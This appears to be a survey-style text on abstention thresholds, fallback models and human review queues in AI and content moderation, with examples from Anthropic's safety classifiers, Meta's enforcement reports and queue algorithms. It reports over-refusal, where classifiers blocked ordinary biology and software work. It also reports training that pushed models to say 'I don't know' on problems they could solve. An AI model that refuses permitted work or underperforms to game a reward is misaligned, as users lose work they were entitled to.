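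Bachar and colleagues report that varying the cost ratio between 0.4 and 0.9 doesn't change how the methods rank. Their published sensitivity table can't confirm this, because it covers only their own rule at a fixed threshold. Its middle column also appears to repeat the dollar amounts, while the columns on either side use the cost of one error as the unit. On the reconstructed figures for gpt-4o-mini, the ratio changes whether the rule beats no review. The rule would save the cost of about 41 errors at a ratio of 0.4 and lose the cost of about 33 at 0.9.

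Neither the price of a review nor the price of an error includes b, the user's loss from a review. When an author waits for a correct decision, the company loses money only if the delay drives customers away, and the formula doesn't count that loss. It also leaves out harm during the wait and gives misses and false alarms the same price. If each review caused the user a loss equal to even a fifth of the price of an error, 84% of the reviewed answers would have to be wrong for review to be worthwhile. For gpt-4o-mini, about 68% were wrong. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with severity, the reviewer's expertise and the platform's tolerance for risk.

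### How the abstention reward sets the abstention rate

Researchers can isolate the effect of the fallback's payoff in experiments with language models by changing only that payoff. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did this with two small open models and questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the researchers gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know".

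With these rewards, the average reward for answering is 2q − 1, where q is the chance of being right. Under Chow's rule, a model should therefore answer only when q is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the fallback reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Granite (2B) abstains | Qwen (4B) abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
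| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a random guess among four answers did as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose from 0 to 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10% of all questions and its right answers from 56% to 48%. About two thirds of the additional abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

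A cut-off applied question by question is a harder way to explain Granite's sudden shift. Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly, so once the reward for abstaining was 0, saying "I don't know" to everything earned more than answering everything. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a similar effect with grade-school maths problems. Their model initially solved 70% of the problems it answered. When the reward for "I don't know" was far enough above the average reward for answering, the trained model answered at most a fifth of the problems, so it must have abstained on many that it could solve. No run ended this way when answering earned more on average. Training can thus push a model towards whichever action is better for the average item, which defeats the purpose of a fallback.

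The reward for abstaining doesn't always control how often a model abstains. On maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, and it never did after training with a reward of −0.25, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen an action that the model doesn't take. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. After this fine-tuning, raising the reward from −0.95 to 0 increased abstention on maths from 5% to 96%. But on medical questions, after the same kind of fine-tuning, abstention stayed between 4% and 8% at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1.

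The payoff can also serve as a threshold for a model that is already trained. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small add-on that estimates, after each word or part of a word, whether the answer in progress will turn out well. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. On olympiad maths problems, one model was right 16% of the time when it always answered, and 64% of the time on the 10% of problems where the system let it finish.

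The researchers also tested the system on prompts that can draw toxic replies. When it stopped 30% of the replies, all the rest were non-toxic, whereas the best alternative method had to stop 60%. This measure doesn't count how many of the stopped replies would have been harmless, though users lose out when those are stopped. The researchers chose what share of replies to stop, then set the threshold to match. They note that setting the threshold from the fallback's actual value would require better-calibrated estimates.

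Davidov and colleagues leave a reward that depends on the situation to future work, since an answer that is nearly finished may be worth completing even at moderate confidence. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *TIAR*. Because rewards of +1, −1 and 0 fix the cut-off at an even chance of being right, they replace the 0 with 1 − 2q, where q is the chance of being right. This doesn't move the cut-off, because 1 − 2q exceeds the expected reward for answering, 2q − 1, exactly when q is below one half. It does give the model a stronger incentive on questions far from the cut-off. In a single training run, the method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. The adjustment also depends only on q, so it can't account for a clinician needing the answer more than an idle user does.

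For a moderation classifier, the reward for abstaining is the negative of the operator's estimate of the loss from using the fallback. Raising this reward from −0.25 to 0 increased Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78%. This sensitivity is another reason to apply thresholds to an already trained classifier when b is uncertain.

### Requests sent to a weaker model

The figures below come from deployed systems and reflect real traffic, but they rest on companies' estimates, their own tests and before-and-after comparisons. None comes from an experiment that gave the fallback to a random half of users.

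Refusal rates on ordinary traffic look small when averaged over all users. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Anthropic's early data, reports that Fable 5's safety classifiers triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that a separate restriction, on requests about developing frontier language models, affects roughly 0.03% of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems for screening chatbot conversations. It measures refusals in the first week after each system went live and describes the final version's rate as acceptable.

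A refusal rate across all traffic includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic refused wrongly. It also gives little information about the people affected. If one request in a thousand came from AI researchers and the restriction affected nobody else, a rate of 0.03% would mean that 30% of their requests were refused.

This kind of loss fell heavily on biology users when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted, because misuse could be catastrophic. The thresholds show why a company might do this. As an invented example, suppose that misuse is 100,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, that the weaker model provides 5% of the dangerous help, and that a harmless user loses a fifth of the value by getting its answer instead. Rerouting is then best when the chance of misuse is between about 2 and 160 in a million,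 and blocking outright is best above that. According to Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, some higher-risk requests fall back to a less capable model and others are blocked.

How much biology users lost from the fallback depends on what it is compared with. The company says it would otherwise have held the whole model back for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, biology users lost little, and people in other fields gained early access. An unrestricted model would have been much more useful to biology users, and it still would be for those working in virology, toxicology or molecular design.

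For the August update, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks measures the benefit to users. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would generally still catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but its announcement gives no miss rate, so the size of any increase in risk is unknown. There may have been none if the classifier simply became better at telling harmless requests from the rest.

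The hidden restriction on AI development shows that the harm to each affected user can rise as the number of affected users falls. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and catch very few harmless requests. The company told Fortune that false positives might rise as it refined the classifiers. If a visible safeguard catches three times as many harmless requests, it is better for users only if telling them reduces the harm from each false positive by more than two thirds. That seems plausible when the alternative is a secretly weakened answer that the user relies on.

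Some fallbacks are hard for users to avoid, even when the switch is visible. The checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Rephrasing the question won't help in that case. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how businesses that build on Fable 5 can detect a block and pass the request to another model, which adds work for the developer.

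it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters blocked ordinary software tasks. These show that the problem exists, but people who had no trouble have little reason to post, so complaints can't show how common it is.

### Meta's looser enforcement

In January 2025, Meta relaxed some of its content rules and began to require more confidence before its automated systems removed a post, which raised the upper of the two thresholds. Since then, the company has reported figures on both kinds of error, but only as comparisons over time.

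Wrongful removals fell quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while rule-breaking content stayed about as common in most categories. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that weekly mistakes in the US were down by more than 75%. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, which summarizes the third-quarter figures, gives a global fall of more than 90%.

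A platform can make fewer wrongful removals by removing less, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that total removals also fell. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, would help show whether removals also became more accurate. But Meta first published global precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so there is no comparable figure from before the policy changes. For that quarter, Particle.news reports precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, with at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of June 2026.

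Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines its measure of mistakes as the number of harmless items wrongly removed by automated systems or reviewers. This count leaves out some of what users lose. For example, it wouldn't include a harmless post that waited a week for approval.

On the other side, violent and graphic content became about three times as common on Facebook over 18 months, though it remained rare.

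| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta has explained each rise differently. According to Engadget, it attributed the first to more sharing of such content and to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. According to Meta's third-quarter report, quoted by The Post Millennial, a further rise was largely due to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. Meta attributes the rise in 2026 to real-world events. Each explanation is plausible, but only the first includes the stricter removal threshold as part of the cause. Without a group of users still under the old threshold, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase the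 stricter one caused.

The trend also varied by type of content. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Precision on Facebook was about the same as in late 2025. This is consistent with a better classifier catching more harm without a higher share of wrongful removals, but the precision figure covers all categories together.

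Later comparisons will be even harder. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company's next reports will use AI tools to help measure how common rule-breaking content is, so a change in labelling could again change the figures.

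## Human review as a fallback when reviewers are scarce

When reviewers are scarce, each item that a classifier sends to review delays the items behind it, so the loss per abstention rises with the number of abstentions. Chow's rule and the two-threshold rule both treat that loss as constant.

Take a single reviewer who needs one minute for the average post. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where posts arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

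review time / (1 − load)

where load is the work arriving as a share of what the reviewer can handle. At a load of 80%, 48 posts arrive per hour and the average time is 5 minutes. At 95%, 57 arrive per hour and the average time is 20 minutes. If the classifier handles 1,000 posts an hour, raising its abstention rate from 4.8% to 5.7% is enough to cause this.

Each extra post also makes other posts wait longer, so the average delay understates its effect. The total delay it adds is the review time divided by (1 − load)². For a one-minute review, that is 25 minutes at 80% load and 400 minutes at 95%, of which 380 are delays to other posts.

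Suppose each minute of waiting causes a loss of 0.01, while a miss still causes a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. At 80% load, one more review adds a loss of 0.25, so review is the best action when the probability of harm is between 0.025 and 0.75. At 95% load, it adds a loss of 4, and review isn't the best action for any post once the added loss exceeds 0.91. An operator who looked only at the average wait would estimate this loss at 0.2 and keep sending posts to review.

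Posts wait less when a large team shares one queue. With 100 such reviewers at 95% load, a post would wait about six seconds for review. But platforms divide reviewers by language and skill, so the queue for a less common language may be more like the single reviewer's. No team can keep up if posts arrive faster than it can review them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) relates this limit to the abstention rate: the arrival rate times the share of posts sent to review must stay below the number of reviewers times each one's speed.

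### Facebook's queue simulator

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook simulates its review queues. Formulas like the one above assume steady arrivals and staffing, which Facebook doesn't have. The harm from a post also depends on how many people will see it, and its severity is unknown until someone reviews it. Live experiments are difficult because reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one affects the others. QUEST instead tests a different set-up by replaying past posts, using their review times and view counts and the reviewers' schedules and skills.

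In one example, reviewers in Texas take over a second queue, which raises their work from 1,601 to 1,653 hours. They have 1,660 hours available, so their load rises from 96.4% to 99.6%. With this 3% increase in work, the average time to a decision rises sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds, which is close to the eightfold rise that the single-reviewer formula gives.

Facebook also uses QUEST to choose the order of reviews. One formula ranks each post by the sum of its estimated chance of needing escalation and a term that grows while it waits. Giving waiting time more weight reduced missed deadlines but made urgent posts wait longer. Another test compared ranking the queues strictly by importance with reserving 40% of reviews for a less important group. Strict ranking prevented more harm for the effort when reviewers were scarce, while the reserved share did better when there were more reviewers.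 However, strict ranking can leave a low-ranked queue with no reviews. The paper's graphs have disguised scales, so they show only the direction of these effects.

An operator could use such a simulator to see how a new threshold would affect the queue before changing the abstention rate. QUEST's main metrics cover queue length, workload and the value of reviews, but not how often reviewers are wrong.

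### An abstention rule that depends on the queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, include the queue in the abstention rule itself. In their model, the system makes three decisions:

- classification: whether a new post stays up or comes down for now
- admission: whether the post joins the review queue
- scheduling: which waiting post the next reviewer gets

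Every post therefore has a provisional status while it waits for review, and the reviewer reverses that status if it is wrong. Posts are grouped into types, and posts of the same type look the same to the classifier. Each post does harm or good at a constant rate over a known lifetime, but only a reviewer can tell which.

The researchers divide the system's loss into three parts. Idiosyncrasy loss comes from treating an unreviewed post like the rest of its type. If half of a type's posts do one unit of harm per period and the other half do one unit of good, leaving them all up or removing them all loses an average of 0.5 per post per period. If 95% are harmful, removing them all loses only 0.05. Delay loss accumulates at the same rate while a post waits for review. Classification loss arises when the system has too few labels to know whether a type should stay up or come down, and picks the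 worse option.

Their first algorithm, BACID, assumes that the system already knows how harmful each type is on average and how much its posts vary. It sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the loss per period without a review, ℓ is the post's lifetime and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(K × longest lifetime), where K is the number of types. The next reviewer gets the oldest post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

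One simulation used two types of artificial posts, mostly harmless and borderline, both with lifetimes of 500 periods. With these settings, BACID sends a mostly harmless post to review only if at most one other post of its type is waiting, and a borderline post only if at most five others of its type are, so the queue can never exceed eight posts. Staffing switched between nine reviewers and two. Even two reviewers would clear eight posts in about 80 periods, well within the posts' lifetimes. Sending everything to review would have left about 110,000 posts waiting after 500,000 periods.

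Lykouris and Weng measured regret against an ideal system with the same review capacity but no waiting. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse, even the one that adjusted its admissions to the known arrival rates and staffing.

They also proved that BACID's average regret grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime. For policies that review everything or nothing, regret can grow in proportion to the lifetime. Ignoring constants, a lifetime of 10,000 periods gives a regret of 100 at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Fixed thresholds can do as badly as reviewing nothing, because all the traffic might fall just outside the review band. The guarantee allows arrivals and staffing to vary, but it weakens if the ideal system used for comparison can save posts for reviewers who come on duty later.

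### Labels that arrive late or never

Reviews also produce training labels, but only for posts in the queue, and only once a reviewer reaches them. The system can't learn from posts it leaves out of the queue, just as it can't learn from held posts that nobody reviews.

Lykouris and Weng show that a standard way to learn in such settings, which assumes that each review has the highest value consistent with the existing labels, can fail. In their simulation, half of the text posts were harmful and stayed relevant for 10,000 periods, while 95% of the videos were harmful and stayed relevant for 1,000. The admission rule let about 35 text posts wait for review at a time, but never more than eight videos. Reviewers always served the longer queue, so they saw none of the roughly 38,000 videos. Without any video labels, the system's estimate of the videos' average harm stayed at zero and it left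 them all up, which does 19 times as much harm as removing them all.

The improved algorithm, OLBACID, adds a second queue that holds a single post of a type the system can't yet confidently keep or remove. Reviewers always take that post first. In the simulation, OLBACID learned early to remove videos. The extra regret from having to learn shrinks the longer the system runs. A further version handles many types by sharing what it learns between posts with similar features and by grouping posts by how quickly reviewers can handle them.

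These guarantees assume that reviewers are always right and that the harmfulness of each type doesn't change. A new kind of post gets labels quickly if the classifier recognises it as a new type. But if a coded threat has the same features as familiar banter, the classifier groups it with a type that already has plenty of labels, so the system does not prioritise it for the reserved place.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for a language model whose confidence may be misleading. Its algorithm, KL-PBD, learns from experts' answers how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and uses cautious estimates of that accuracy to decide which queries to send to the experts. With K confidence levels and T queries, the algorithm's total regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.003 per query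 for 10 levels and a million queries. An operator could use the algorithm without calibrating the model first, but would still depend on labels that arrive late and cover only the reviewed cases.

### When the queue is full

A new meme, a news event or a deliberate flood of odd posts can trigger many abstentions at once. Suppose 600 such posts arrive in an hour at the single reviewer's queue, which normally runs at 80% load. If the reviewer keeps up with the ordinary posts, there is time for only 12 of the extra ones an hour, so 588 are still waiting when the hour ends and clearing them takes another 49 hours. At 95% load, it would take 199 hours, or more than eight days.

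The platform needs a default for the 588 posts in the meantime. The table compares the total losses from different defaults at 80% load, using the same losses for misses and false alarms as before. These posts are less urgent than those in the first example. Each hour that a harmless post is on hold causes its author a loss of 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, the same as for a wrongful block. The example assumes that held posts are hidden, reviewers are always right, and the ordinary posts are all harmless.

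| Default for the flood | 2% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 118 | 2,940 |
| Block | 576 | 294 |
| Hold, review in order of arrival | 717 | 648 |
| Hold, review after ordinary posts | 459 | 234 |

Holding the posts in the ordinary queue is worse than blocking them in both cases, because it makes about 2,350 ordinary posts that arrive over the next two days wait almost five hours on average. Reviewing the flood after the ordinary posts avoids this delay. Holding is then the best default when half of the flood is harmful, but allowing is much better when only 2% is. At 95% load, holding would save only about 5% compared with blocking, since most reviews would come too late to help the people who posted.

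The best default therefore depends on how much of the flood is harmful, which is hard to know for novel content. Reviewing 50 posts chosen at random would take the reviewer 50 minutes. If none were harmful, the harmful share of the whole flood would probably be below 6%, and allowing the rest would be the best default under these assumptions. Lykouris and Weng's reserved place in the queue serves a similar purpose, and their algorithm then sets the default separately for each type.

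A sample gives little protection against rare but severe harm. If an attacker hid six dangerous posts among 594 harmless ones, a random sample of 50 would miss all six about 59% of the time. If each dangerous post allowed causes a loss of 1,000, allowing all 600 posts would be far worse than holding or blocking them. When such harm is plausible, the platform should hold the posts even if the sample is clean.

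Posts can return to the review queue whether they are allowed or blocked. Users can report allowed posts, and at Facebook each report creates a review job, so two reports about one post can create two jobs. Blocked authors can appeal, and their appeals may also need a reviewer. If the posts are near-copies, one review could settle many of them, though small changes in wording can alter the right decision.

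*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system whose classifier becomes less reliable while its reviewers are busy. The best policy sends fewer cases to review as the queue grows, but more as the classifier gets worse. A flood of novel content lengthens the queue and makes the classifier worse at the same time. Beyond a certain combination of arrival rate and classifier unreliability, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly, so the operator has to add reviewers, limit incoming posts or accept more harm.

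The method in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* accepts more errors when reviewers are scarce. For each item, its classifier gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and abstains unless the set has exactly one label. When reviewers are at capacity, the system lowers that probability, which makes the sets smaller and sends fewer items to review. The guarantee still holds, but only at the lower probability.

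### Delays and mistakes in practice

Published review times vary widely between platforms. Social Media Today reports that TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. The median time to action on reports of illegal hate speech in the EU was 3.05 hours in the second half of 2025. *January 2025* (2026), a transparency report from the social app Jodel, gives an average of 32 minutes for reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia in the first half of 2025. That average covers about 640,000 reports and excludes automated actions.

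Jodel measures this time from a user's report to the action taken, so the figure excludes any time the post was up before the report. A platform may also review user reports in a different order from classifier abstentions. Even with a median of three hours, the slowest cases can wait several days.

Reviewers may also become scarcer. EMARKETER's *TikTok reduces human oversight as AI drives moderation at scale*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that TikTok was laying off hundreds of UK workers as it moved more moderation to AI. If most of the remaining human work consists of cases the software can't resolve, each review may take longer, and a queue with fewer posts could still take more work.

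A busy queue gives reviewers a strong reason to hurry. If the single reviewer at 95% load spent 30 seconds on each post instead of a minute, the load would fall to 47.5% and the average time to a decision from 20 minutes to less than one. A manager who tracked only decision time would see a great improvement even if the number of mistakes doubled. For the middling-confidence items in Hu's benchmark, a rise in reviewers' error rate from 10% to 15% would make review worse than the classifier's decisions.

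*Queue & AI* (2026) predicts a related effect when people check an AI system's output. Each check delays every waiting task, so as the queue grows, reviewers check only the outputs that seem most likely to be wrong, and more of the AI's mistakes get through unchecked. This prediction comes from a model, and no public study appears to measure how moderators' error rates change with queue length.

Disputes with platforms provide only indirect evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, received more than 24,000 disputes about social media decisions in the year to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, or 52% for content the platform had removed. People are more likely to dispute decisions that look wrong, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower. Eligible disputes were nine times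 as numerous in March 2026 as in April 2025, but that could reflect wider awareness of the service as easily as worse moderation.
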